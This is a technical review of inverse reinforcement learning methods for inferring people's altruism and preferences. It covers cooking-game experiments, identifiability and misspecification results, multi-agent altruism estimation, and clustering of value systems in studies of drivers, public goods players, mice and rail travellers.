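Villin and colleagues used simulated experts to measure how much this matters. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, gave each learning method 100 demonstrations, and tested the results in 1,000 new environments. They recorded each method's largest loss of true reward in any new environment, multiplied by 100. For inverse reinforcement learning, this loss was 3.2 when the method learned in turn from ten environments that all differed from each other about equally, and 18.2 when it learned from only one. For behaviour cloning in one environment, it was 15.1.

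A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than simple copying, which weakens the usual argument for inferring rewards at all. This also makes the lack of a comparison with a copying program more serious in Oliveira and colleagues' tests, because their agents learned from a single kitchen. The simulations favoured reward learning in other ways too, since they gave the program the relevant features and the expert's noise level.

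Choosing the environments well helped most when some were much more informative than others. A program that always chose the most informative environment then had a loss of 12.6, compared with 19.6 for taking them in turn. In a second experiment, with mazes, the program often chose ones where the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then moved at random, which showed it had no preference among the other squares. The equivalent in the cooking game would be a shared counter that the other cook cannot reach. People who still left onions there would have some reason other than helping the other cook make soup.

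When several rewards explain the behaviour equally well, researchers have to choose one before they can transfer it to a new setting. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) make this choice explicit by fixing the average reward in each state under a policy they choose. They also measure rewards in units of the demonstrator's noise. This is harmless with one demonstrator but confusing when comparing two groups, because a value of 2 represents a stronger preference in an erratic group than in a consistent one.

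### Preferences or mistakes?

Varying the kitchen can separate the rows of the first table only because the noisy-choice formula links reward to action in the same way each time. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without such a formula. They call the link a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and that includes all of a person's biases and errors. An analyst can observe the policy but not the reward or the planner, and for any reward, some planner produces the observed policy. Unlike the ambiguity from shaping, this one can remain even if the analyst observes the person's behaviour in every possible environment.

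Choosing the simplest explanation can lead to an empty one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and has a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.

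Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, so that the planner seeks out what the person dislikes, the behaviour is unchanged and the program grows by only a few symbols. The cooking formula allows the same reversal. With β = −1, a sharing rate of 16 percent gives λ = 2.66, which describes a cook who cares far more about their neighbour than about themselves and tends to do the opposite of what they want. We reject this description because we assume that people mostly pursue what they value, but we cannot infer that from the sharing rate.

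The proofs make the mild assumption that reversals and similar operations are short in the programming language used. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation we would accept is more complicated than the empty ones, because real biases take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, for example, an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

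They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. This complicates comparisons of altruism between cultures. An analyst who treats one group's unreturned gifts as generosity and another's as poor play is relying on a view of what sensible people do, and the estimates of λ will partly reflect that view.

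Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that a program could use too. Some researchers model particular biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, and estimate them together with the preferences. Others start by assuming noisy rationality and let the planner adapt to the data. A third approach adds a different kind of evidence. Skalse and colleagues proved that when two sources are ambiguous in different ways, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

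In the cooking game, participants could first play a round in a kitchen with no shared counter. Their mistakes there could not come from generosity or spite, so the round would give an estimate of each group's β. This also assumes that people are as consistent in deciding whether to share as in making soup, but that is a much weaker assumption than that both groups are equally skilled.

### A slightly wrong model of choice

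Real cooks do not follow the noisy-choice formula exactly, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the answer. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that assuming the wrong β does little harm. If people choose noisily, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the analyst observed those people.

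In the first table, β changed λ from spite to altruism because converting the reward to λ requires assuming that an onion costs its giver exactly 1. The formula makes sharing worth 1.66 less than keeping at β = 1 and 0.33 less at β = 5. The second reward is the first divided by five, so both rank keeping above sharing. If costs and benefits varied enough to estimate the giver's weight on their own reward as well as on the other cook's, a wrong β would scale both weights by the same factor, and λ, which is their ratio, would not change.

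Errors in the discount factor or the transition rule are more serious, because the same proofs then do not guarantee that the learned reward has the right best policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between the learned and true rewards from 0 to 1, ignoring shaping and changes of scale. They showed that however small the error in either input, the distance can reach about 0.5, at which point the two rewards are almost unrelated. In 2022 they had presumed that a small error of this kind would have a small effect.

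Potential shaping allows the same behaviour to fit different levels of altruism. Suppose the cooks' discount factor is 0.95 and the analyst assumes 0.94. The analyst's program can add shaping terms from any potential, calculated at 0.94, to the reward it learns without changing its predictions. If the potential is 1,000 for an onion on the counter, these terms cancel at 0.94 but leave a penalty of 10 (0.01 × 1,000) at 0.95 for each onion put there. An agent that used the learned reward with the correct discount factor would therefore appear averse to sharing. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the potential is larger.

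This is a worst case, and a program that favours small weights would be unlikely to choose such a potential. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, but only if the true reward is among those that remain. They conclude that researchers who want to learn people's preferences, not just imitate their behaviour, should use the method cautiously and examine the learned rewards.

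The transition rule is the more worrying assumption in a study of altruism, because people act on what they believe will happen. A participant who expected the other cook, a bot, to return the favour would have seen sharing partly as a trade, but in a model based on the bot's actual behaviour, the reward function would account for the sharing. If one group trusts strangers more than another, it could appear more altruistic only because its members expect more favours in return.

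### Motives that no feature describes

A learned reward can depend only on the features that researchers supply. When people act on something else, the fitting procedure still has to reproduce their behaviour, so it puts weight on whichever supplied feature correlates best with the missing one.

The bot's calls for help, which Oliveira and colleagues left out of their network's inputs, provide an example. One group of cooks might share 40 percent of the time when the bot has just called and 8 percent of the time otherwise. If they hear a call on a quarter of their trips, they share 16 percent of their onions. A second group might respond to calls in the same way but walk more slowly. The bot passes the counter more often during each of their trips, so they hear a call on half of them and share 24 percent. A reward function with no input for calls can fit both groups only by giving the second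 a higher value for an onion on the counter, which makes the slower walkers appear more generous.

The network also had no input for the time left in the round. Participants lost nothing by giving away an onion they had picked up too late to use in a soup, so those who tracked the time might have shared more near the end. The network could only have represented this extra sharing as a preference for the counter.

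A learned reward that omits relevant features can also do damage when an agent pursues it. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that maximising such a reward can, under certain conditions, lead to arbitrarily bad results. For instance, an agent that values onions on the counter has no reason to stop adding them when the other cook has more than they can use.

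Each added input is another possible explanation for the same 16 percent, so adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. But some missing motives are easy to test for. Oliveira and colleagues could use their existing recordings to compare how often each group shared just after the bot called and how often it shared without a call. If the two groups matched in both situations, the difference between their agents would come from how often each group heard the bot call.

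## Can altruism be identified by watching people with different partners?

Cooks who leave 16 percent of their onions on the counter for a partner who uses them could be spiteful, indifferent or fairly altruistic. A partner who never collects the onions would help to tell them apart. The cost of giving c stays at 1, the benefit b falls from 1 to 0, and the noisy-choice formula predicts a different response from each kind of cook:

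| Consistency β | Altruism weight λ | Sharing with a partner who collects | Sharing with a partner who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.66 | 16% | 27% |
| 1.66 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 16% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 16% | Almost never |

The altruists stop sharing because their onions no longer help anyone, and the spiteful cook shares more for the same reason. Villin and Dimitrakakis built on this idea by proving that, under certain assumptions, watching each agent with two different sets of partners is enough to determine its altruism exactly. They then tested the idea on simulated agents.

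They use "group" to mean any set of agents who play a game together, such as the two cooks on a shift, whereas Oliveira and colleagues compared cultures. The same agent can play in several teams, and λ is a property of the agent, not the team.

### Caring about a partner's reward

Villin and Dimitrakakis work in multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a separate reward function for each of several agents who affect one another. In a team of n agents, they assume that agent i acts on the reward

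R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) × (sum of the other agents' own rewards)

where r_i is what the agent wants for itself. Dividing by n − 1 turns the sum into an average. With two cooks, R₁ is simply r₁ + λ₁r₂. If every agent has a λ of −1, the team's rewards always add up to zero and the game is purely competitive. If every agent has a λ of n − 1, they all have the same reward and the game is purely cooperative.

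An agent's own reward depends only on the situation and its own action, so leaving an onion on the counter gives the other cook no immediate reward. An altruistic cook values the act for what the partner will later do with the onion, so watching the cook with different partners is informative about its altruism.

The model also assumes that agents know each other's own rewards and that each agent has the same λ towards everyone. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider the first assumption reasonable for people who are familiar with one another. Without it, agents would change their behaviour as they learned what their partners wanted.

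Finally, the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, meaning each follows the noisy-choice rule and correctly anticipates how the others behave. The noise helps the analyst infer rewards because, as Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) point out in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one equilibrium of perfectly consistent agents can fit many sets of rewards, some of which make the interaction a different kind of game.

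Both pairs of researchers treat the noisy equilibrium as unique, but some games have several. Suppose two cooks each earn 1 if they pass on the same side of a corridor and 0 if they don't. When β is above 2, there are three noisy equilibria: both usually keep left, both usually keep right, or both choose each side half the time. The theorem still holds, because it relies on equations that are true in any noisy equilibrium. But a program that calculates only one equilibrium for each candidate reward could infer the wrong reward.

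### How a second team pins down λ

Taking logarithms of the noisy-choice rule gives, for each situation s and action a,

(1/β) ln π_i(a|s) = r_i(s, a) + λ_i r̄(s) + γE[V_i(s′)] − V_i(s)

Here r̄(s) is the average of the partners' own rewards in that situation, V_i is the total value the agent expects from then on, and γ is the discount factor. An analyst who knows β can calculate the left side from behaviour. With only one team, the analyst cannot rule out potential shaping on the right side, even if they already know λ.

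Changing an agent's team changes r̄, V_i and the chances of reaching each next situation, but not r_i or λ_i. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that if every agent appears in two teams that behave differently enough, the policies determine each λ_i exactly and each agent's own reward r_i up to a constant. Putting every agent in two teams takes only one more agent than the game has places. For example, three cooks in a two-person kitchen can form three pairs, with each cook in two of them.

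Under the theorem, two partners behave differently enough if no shaping works with both, apart from adding a constant. A partner's habits determine what usually follows from an agent's actions, so an onion on the counter may lead to a soup with one partner and to a cluttered counter with another. Shaping terms that cancel with the first partner therefore generally don't cancel with the second. For a kitchen with 1,000 situations, the theorem's condition is that a matrix with 2,000 columns, 1,000 for each team, has rank 1,999. If the two partners behaved identically, the rank would be only 1,000, and the second team would add no information.

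To see why this fixes λ, suppose an analyst's estimate of λ_i is too high by δ. The right side of the equation is then too large by δ·r̄(s), and another term must offset this error. The value terms can't, because they can change only by a constant, while r̄ varies across situations. The agent's own reward can't either, because it must be the same in both teams, while r̄ differs between them. The analyst could shrink the partners' rewards, but those rewards would then no longer explain the partners' own choices.

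Villin and Dimitrakakis rule out these adjustments one at a time, but a combination of them works in one special case. If every agent has a λ of −1, the analyst can add the same bonus for a situation to everyone's own reward. Each agent gains the bonus and loses the average of its partners' bonuses, so nobody's behaviour changes in any team. The agents' own rewards are then uncertain by more than a constant. This does not affect λ, and people are unlikely to have a λ of exactly −1. For two-player games that are competitive from the start, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a similar rank condition for the reward to be unique.

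The assumption that everyone shares one known β matters more in practice. Suppose the second of two cooks is twice as consistent as the first, but the analyst assumes that both have the first cook's β. The second cook's own reward then looks twice as large as it is. To fit both cooks' behaviour, the analyst has to halve the first cook's λ and double the second's.

A third cook with the assumed β would reveal the mistake, because the first cook would seem to care half as much about the second cook as about the third. But that difference is evidence of a mistake only if λ is the same towards everyone. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) aims to estimate rewards and consistency together in competitive games, which requires fixing the overall size of the reward parameters in advance.

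### Estimating altruism from a limited record

The theorem applies to perfectly known policies. For real records, Villin and Dimitrakakis developed two Bayesian methods. Both start from a prior, which is a judgement of how plausible each combination of rewards and altruism weights is, and revise it to fit the data. Neither requires a known value of β, because both average over a range of values.

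The direct method computes the equilibrium that a candidate set of rewards would lead to, then computes how probable the recorded actions would be in that equilibrium. This is slow, and it assumes that the agents are in equilibrium.

The policy-first method first estimates, from the actions alone, which policies the agents were probably following, then favours rewards under which those policies would be nearly optimal. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two measures of how close the policies are to optimal. The best-response gap is the most that any agent could gain by switching to another policy. The stability gap, which is much easier to calculate, is the distance between an agent's policy and a noisy best response to its partners' current behaviour. Both are zero in equilibrium, so the method relaxes the equilibrium assumption without dropping it. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether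 either gap captures human irrationality.

The first test used random games with three players, 512 situations and five actions. Four agents played in four different teams, and every method received 200 demonstrations of 1,000 steps. Methods that used several teams split these demonstrations among the teams, so they had no more data than the others. The table gives the error in the estimated λ, on a scale where guessing scores 1.

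| Method | Several teams | One team |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policy-first, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | Not tested | 0.855 |
| MAAIRL | Not tested | 3.313 |

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAMQL, which estimates the value of each agent's actions by averaging over what the other agents might do. MAAIRL is an older method that trains a reward function and a policy against each other. Villin and Dimitrakakis added altruism weights to both methods and gave them the true β, but did not extend them to several teams, so the fair comparison is with the other one-team results.

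Observing several teams instead of one reduced the best method's error by a factor of about 15. But the direct method did nearly as well with one team, although in theory one team leaves the rewards ambiguous. Presumably its prior, and the fact that all the players' own rewards lay between 0 and 1, ruled out most of the alternatives. In four-player games, however, the direct method was much less reliable, and it got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. With several teams it also took 6,200 seconds, compared with 384 for the policy-first method with the stability gap.

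The policy-first method depends on its prior too. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's further tests, both methods struggled to recover altruism when the prior on rewards was very tight or very loose, and when the agents behaved almost randomly or almost deterministically. Estimates of altruism were more sensitive to these settings than were estimates of the agents' own rewards. Two research teams with different priors could therefore estimate different altruism weights from the same recordings.

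Even the 0.024 error is also fairly large. The scores are squared errors, and λ could lie between −5 and 5, so 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about half a point and 0.352 to about two points. Half a point is half the distance from indifference to equal concern. It is also more than twice the gap between the values that Oliveira and colleagues' two agents put on each other's resource, 0.08 and 0.27. A comparison of cultures could reduce the error by averaging over many people, if the individual misses were independent.

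### When a kind setting does not help

For their second test, Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two working per shift. One chef wants to deliver soups, another to cook them, and the third to do both. All three are mildly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0, and may get in each other's way at the pot. Each method received 1,000 demonstrations, either from one pair or divided among all three pairs.

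The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner that maximised r̂₁ + λ_AI r̂₂, where r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the learned estimates of the replaced and remaining chefs' own rewards. They varied λ_AI from −8 (very hostile) to 8 (very kind) and compared the AI partner with an ideal one that used the true rewards. The imitation error measures how far the AI partner's choices were from the ideal partner's. The partner-value error measures how far the remaining chef's results were from what they would have been with the ideal partner.

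| Method | Altruism error | Own-reward error | Imitation error | Partner-value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, stability gap, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Policy-first, stability gap, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With data from three pairs, the AI partner behaved almost ideally at every setting, even though the data included no kind chefs. Its success came from learning what each chef wanted, since the researchers set λ_AI themselves. If the altruism score uses the same scale as before, its typical error was at least a quarter of a point, as wide as the whole range of the chefs' true λ. The estimates showed that the chefs were close to indifferent, but were probably too imprecise to rank them.

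More worryingly, as the researchers made MAMQL's AI partner kinder, the other chef did no better and sometimes did worse. Villin and Dimitrakakis say this happened because the chefs' own wishes were not fully separated from their attitudes to each other.

A small amount of hostility wrongly included in the learned rewards would not be enough to cause this. Suppose both chefs have a λ of −0.2 and the method wrongly includes their hostility in their own rewards, so that r̂₁ = r₁ − 0.2r₂ and r̂₂ = r₂ − 0.2r₁. With λ_AI at 2, the AI partner would maximise 0.6r₁ + 1.8r₂, which still strongly favours the other chef.

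The method must have badly misestimated what the other chef wanted. For example, a chef who stands in front of the pot to annoy a colleague may appear to enjoy standing there. A kind AI partner would then let the chef stand there, even though the chef would rather have a soup to deliver. Potential shaping can cause a similar error. Shaping terms learned from one pair cancel only while the partner behaves as before, and here the AI has replaced that partner. In both cases, raising λ_AI gives the error more weight.

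Behaviour cloning matched the ideal partner's choices better than MAMQL did, but the other chef did worse with the cloned partner. The cloned partner behaved in the same mildly antisocial way at every setting. A kind chef and a selfish one probably make the same move in most situations, such as carrying a tomato to an empty pot, so the cloned partner was often right. But the other chef's results depend heavily on a few moves, such as passing a tomato or stepping away from the pot, and the cloned partner could not become kinder in those moves. MAMQL's partner did change with the setting, and may have got more of those moves right while making more mistakes elsewhere.

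The evidence for this reversal is stronger for imitation, where the difference is about four standard errors, than for partner value, where it is only about 1.3, from five runs. The one-pair version of the policy-first method shows the same pattern more clearly, with the worst imitation error of the four and the second-best partner value.

### Estimates from drivers, players and mice

All these agents were simulated, and they followed the same kind of noisy equilibrium that the theorem assumes. The kitchen had 3,420 situations, the most that would fit in the computer's memory. The methods were given its transition rule and a million steps of play, which would take a person almost six days at two moves a second. Studies of real behaviour have had much less data.

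Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used 92 merges on a US highway to estimate how much drivers cared about one another. They gave each driver an angle φ and a utility of cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward, so λ is the tangent of φ. An angle of 45 degrees means equal concern, and −45 degrees means wanting to beat the other driver. They learned the rewards from driving data by inverse reinforcement learning, then found the angle whose predicted path best matched the driver's actual path.

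Compared with a model that treated each car alone, estimating the angle during the merge reduced the squared error in predicted positions by 25 percent. Using a constant angle for each driver reduced it by 18 percent, and a model in which selfish drivers respond to each other reduced it by 5 percent. Including the angle, which is meant to represent concern for others, therefore improved the predictions. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others. But a driver whose lane is about to end has more to lose by waiting, and if the reward function understates that urgency, the driver will look competitive. Watching the same people both merge and let others in would help separate competitiveness from urgency, but a recording of one merge doesn't show each driver in both roles. *SocialTraj* (2025) has the same problem because it estimates the same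 kind of angle from a vehicle's path, updating it as the vehicle moves.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that everyone understands everyone else. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) models people who think only a limited number of steps ahead about each other's reasoning, according to *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) models teammates who work out each other's goals as they go. This suits strangers better, but the analyst must infer beliefs as well as rewards.

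The largest human dataset casts doubt on a fixed λ. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games, where contributing money benefits the whole team but costs the contributor. They fitted a model in which each player can switch between a cooperative reward function and a selfish one, and classed the 21.4 percent of players who switched frequently as "Switchers". In the ten-round games, Switchers had about a 50 percent chance of changing each round, whereas a single λ would describe them as moderately altruistic all the time.

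Hausladen and colleagues interpret this as experimentation with strategies, not noise. But a player with a fixed λ and a very low β would also seem to change sides about half the time. Switchers made up 41 percent of players in seven-round games and none in thirty-round games, perhaps because players settle on a strategy or stop being confused. The clusters are also loose, since more than a quarter of the players in the ten-round games resembled another cluster more closely than their own.

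Zhang and colleagues removed a practical obstacle with a method that learns from a fixed set of recordings and needs no transition rule. They applied it to five pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to earn a reward. In each pair one mouse led and the other followed, and the learned rewards suggested that followers valued being close to their partner more than leaders did (P = 0.026). This difference need not reflect sociability, because a follower interested only in food would also have to stay close to earn it. Zhang and colleagues claim only to have found rewards compatible with the behaviour, not the true ones.

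### What a study of people would need

Oliveira and colleagues' cooking game has some of what a human version of Villin and Dimitrakakis's design would need. Researchers can program its bots to behave differently from one another and pair participants from both cultures with the same bots. Each participant would have to play with at least two bots, know what each was trying to earn, and practise until their own behaviour settled. If participants were paid by score, researchers would know how much sharing cost them.

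The researchers would also need to estimate far fewer numbers. Villin and Dimitrakakis's method estimates each chef's own reward separately for every situation and action, which comes to 17,100 numbers per chef. An hour of play could not provide enough data for that, but it might be enough to estimate λ, β and the penalty for walking. A round with no shared counter would help to estimate β for each participant. The researchers could then use a new bot, left out of the estimation, to test whether a participant's λ is the same towards everyone. If it is, the estimate from the first bots should predict how much the participant shares with the new one.

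Choosing the bots is the hardest part, because the design needs partners who behave differently, and people may care more about a partner who treats them well. Participants in Oliveira and colleagues' study shared more after a bot had helped them. If a participant shared more with a helpful bot than with a selfish one just to return a favour, the model would still have to attribute the difference to what the bots did with the onions. It would be safer to use bots that are equally friendly but differ in how much they can use an onion, for instance because only one has a working stove.

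## Does one reward function represent the members of a group?

Researchers can estimate one person's altruism by watching that person cook with several partners. Oliveira and colleagues instead learned a single reward function from the pooled choices of everyone in a cultural group. Such a function can match the group's average exactly without describing any of its members.

### Two kitchens that share a fifth

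In two hypothetical kitchens, sharing an onion lowers the giver's reward by 2 and raises the other cook's by 2, and every cook has a consistency β of 5. In the uniform kitchen, every cook has an altruism weight λ of 0.86 and, by the noisy-choice formula, shares a fifth of their onions. In the mixed kitchen, a fifth of the cooks value the other's reward twice as much as their own (λ = 2) and share almost every onion. The rest don't care about the other cook's reward (λ = 0) and share almost none.

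The maximum entropy loop matches only totals, which are the same in both kitchens, so an analyst who knows β will estimate λ at 0.86 for both. In the mixed kitchen, nobody has a λ near 0.86, and the average is 0.4.

The pooled reward also fits both kitchens equally well. Suppose each kitchen has ten cooks who handle ten onions each. A standard measure of fit is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the recorded choices. For the pooled reward, it is −50 in both kitchens. A model with two reward functions, one for each kind of cook, raises it to −5 in the mixed kitchen, but the analyst can discover this improvement only by tracking which cook handled each onion.

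The error matters most when circumstances change. If the penalty for sharing falls from 2 to 0.5, the pooled reward predicts that both kitchens will share more than 99 percent of their onions. The uniform kitchen will, but the mixed kitchen will share only 26 percent, because its generous cooks were already giving everything away and its indifferent cooks still have little reason to start. A reward that matches a group's average behavior exactly in one layout can therefore fail to predict even the average in another.

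### How much the two groups overlapped

*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the cooking-game study, reports that Latino participants shared more than White participants by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. If sharing followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the two curves would overlap by about 84 percent. A randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. In the same paper, a model using gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 percent of the variation in sharing.

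The overlap figures are rough because sharing did not follow a bell curve. In both groups the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and nobody can share fewer than zero onions. A bell curve with the White group's mean of 0.14 and standard deviation of 0.21 would put a quarter of the group below zero. Presumably many participants shared nothing and a few shared a lot. If half of the Latino participants and two thirds of the White participants shared nothing, a third of random pairs with one person from each group would tie at zero.

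It is harder to tell whether the members of each group differed from one another, because people with the same tendency to share would also have had different scores after one minute of play. Participants put enough onions in their own pots for fewer than three soups each. If every Latino participant had the same tendency to share 0.24 onions per soup, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 0.29. The equivalent figure for White participants would be about 0.22. The recorded standard deviations are 0.28 and 0.21, so the members of each group could all have had the same tendency to share.

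But the averages per soup account for about 300 fewer shared onions than the recordings contain, and both likely explanations imply that people did differ. If 0.24 and 0.14 are really proportions of onions, chance would produce standard deviations of only about 0.14 and 0.11, half of what the researchers recorded. If the averages leave out people who delivered no soup, those people must have shared the missing onions. At about ten onions each, at least 30 participants would have given away everything they picked up, which is close to the mixed kitchen.

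Oliveira and colleagues could check this by comparing Rounds 1 and 3 for the participants who met the selfish bot in between. If the same individuals did most of the sharing in both rounds, the differences between them were not due to luck alone.

Preferences also vary widely among people in the same country. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about their patience, attitude to risk, trust, altruism, and readiness to return favours and to punish unkindness. These preferences differed substantially between countries and even more within them. Oliveira and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that altruism differs between countries. It supports that claim, but it also suggests that knowing someone's country reveals little about how altruistic they are. Some of the variation within countries will be noise in people's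 answers, which largely averages out when countries are compared.

### Several reward functions for one group

Instead of pooling members, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used maximum entropy IRL to learn a separate reward function for each simulated agent. Their firefighter agents weighed two values, professionalism and saving lives no matter what, and the method recovered each agent's weights to within about 0.002. However, the researchers gave the method the agents' exact policies instead of a limited set of demonstrations, which is an unusual advantage.

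The same method was less successful with simulated drivers choosing routes through Shanghai, where fuel-saving roads were often also fast. One driver put no weight on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The learned weights were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, but they led to the same routes. Sorting drivers by their learned weights could therefore put two people with identical behaviour into different groups.

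Real people also supply much less data. Someone who shares a fifth of the time will often share none or four out of ten onions, so a separate λ for each participant in the cooking game would mostly reflect chance.

IRL can also learn one reward function for each of a few types of people, a middle option between one for everybody and one for each person. Babeş and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, adapted IRL to demonstrations from people with different goals. Their method, expectation maximisation, starts with a guess at each type's reward function. It then repeatedly calculates the probability that each demonstration came from each type and relearns each type's reward, giving more weight to the demonstrations that probably belong to it.

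Suppose the current guess is that a fifth of cooks are generous and share 90 percent of the time, while the rest share 5 percent of the time. A cook who shares three onions out of five then has a 94 percent probability of being generous, even though generous cooks are rarer, because 0.2 × 0.9³ × 0.1² is much larger than 0.8 × 0.05³ × 0.95². In the second step, this cook's choices will count almost entirely towards the generous type's reward.

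The analyst has to choose the number of types in advance. Choi and Kim (2012) removed this requirement in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* by using a prior that allows any number of types but favours few. Both methods need repeated observations of the same person. If each cook handled a single onion, no algorithm could distinguish the uniform kitchen from the mixed one, because their records would be identical.

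Economists have sorted real people into a small number of types by how much they care about others. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2019) found three types, based on how participants chose to divide money. Strongly altruistic people put a fairly large weight on the other person's payoff, and moderately altruistic people put a smaller weight on it. The third type was selfish when ahead and put a negative weight on the other's payoff when behind. No type was purely selfish, and people's types were stable over time. The three types predicted behavior in other games almost as well as separate estimates for each participant did.

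Even assigning each person a single type may be too coarse. Hausladen and colleagues' Switchers kept changing between cooperation and selfishness, so a model that gives each player one type would describe them as badly as a pooled reward describes the mixed kitchen.

### The value system of a society

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit account of how to summarise a group with several reward functions. It defines a society's value system as having two parts. The first is a shared understanding of what each value means, called a grounding, which gives every option a score on each value. For example, it might score a train journey on comfort. The second is a small set of weightings of those values. Each member is assigned to one weighting, and members who share a weighting form a cluster.

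This scheme can represent altruism if a cook's two values are their own reward and the other cook's. A λ of 2 then corresponds to weights of one third and two thirds, and a λ of 0 to weights of 1 and 0. The scheme cannot represent spite because the weights cannot be negative.

The researchers judge a proposed value system by three measures, all of which rely on asking people to compare pairs of options:

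- Coherence is the agreement between the learned grounding and people's own judgements about a single value, such as which of two journeys is more comfortable. It is 1 minus the average share of comparisons on which they disagree.
- Representativeness is the agreement between each member's overall preferences and those of the cluster they belong to, again 1 minus the average share of disagreements.
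- Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters disagree. A value near zero means that at least two clusters are practically duplicates.

Unlike the average sharing rate, representativeness distinguishes the two kitchens. Suppose every cook says whether they would rather keep an onion or share it. The pooled λ of 0.86 slightly favours keeping. Every cook in the uniform kitchen also prefers keeping, so its representativeness is 1. In the mixed kitchen, the generous fifth prefer sharing, so representativeness is 0.8. With two clusters, it rises to 1.

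The measure is an average, though, so it can hide a minority that the model fits badly. A score of 0.9 could mean that the model is wrong about every member a tenth of the time, or that it is always wrong about a tenth of the members. Anyone using the measure to claim that a model represents a group should also report the scores of the members the model fits worst.

Giving every member a separate weighting would maximise representativeness, so the 2025 algorithm also takes conciseness into account. It looks for a high ratio of conciseness to remaining disagreement, subject to the best possible coherence. Like Babeş and colleagues' method, it alternates between two steps. First, it assigns each member entirely to the cluster that best predicts their stated preferences. Then it adjusts the grounding and the clusters' weights to reduce the remaining errors, while rewarding distinct clusters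 and applying a growing penalty if coherence falls.

This procedure can settle on a poor arrangement because members stay in the cluster that already suits them. An outer loop therefore keeps several candidate solutions and works on one at a time, usually one of the better ones. Sometimes it first alters the candidate at random by adding or removing a cluster and perturbing the weights.

### Rail travellers in Switzerland

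Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the 2025 algorithm on choices that 388 rail travellers in Switzerland had made. Each traveller had chosen nine times between two hypothetical journeys, which differed in time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that travellers cared about three values: speed, low cost and comfort.

A single weighting matched 80.7 percent of the average traveller's choices, and using a separate weighting for each of three clusters matched 84.5 percent. With nine choices per traveller, that is about one more matched choice for every three travellers. Some improvement was inevitable, because each traveller was assigned to the cluster that best fitted their choices.

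| Cluster | Travellers (average) | Main weight | Agreement with members' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 on comfort | 86.5% |
| Speed | 88 | 0.70 on time | 79.7% |
| Thrift | 38 | 0.89 on cost | 81.6% |

The clusters were well separated, with a conciseness of 0.43 in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' table of results, although their text gives 46.1 percent. The clusters were also consistent with information that the algorithm never received. Business travellers made up 23 percent of the speed cluster but 9 percent of the sample, and shoppers made up 16 percent of the thrift cluster but 8 percent of the sample.

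This pattern also suggests that the clusters may not be types of people. Someone who pays for speed on a business trip may look for the cheapest train on a shopping trip. Each traveller in the study had only one kind of trip. The same could happen in the cooking game, where a cook who seems selfish may only have been trying to finish a soup.

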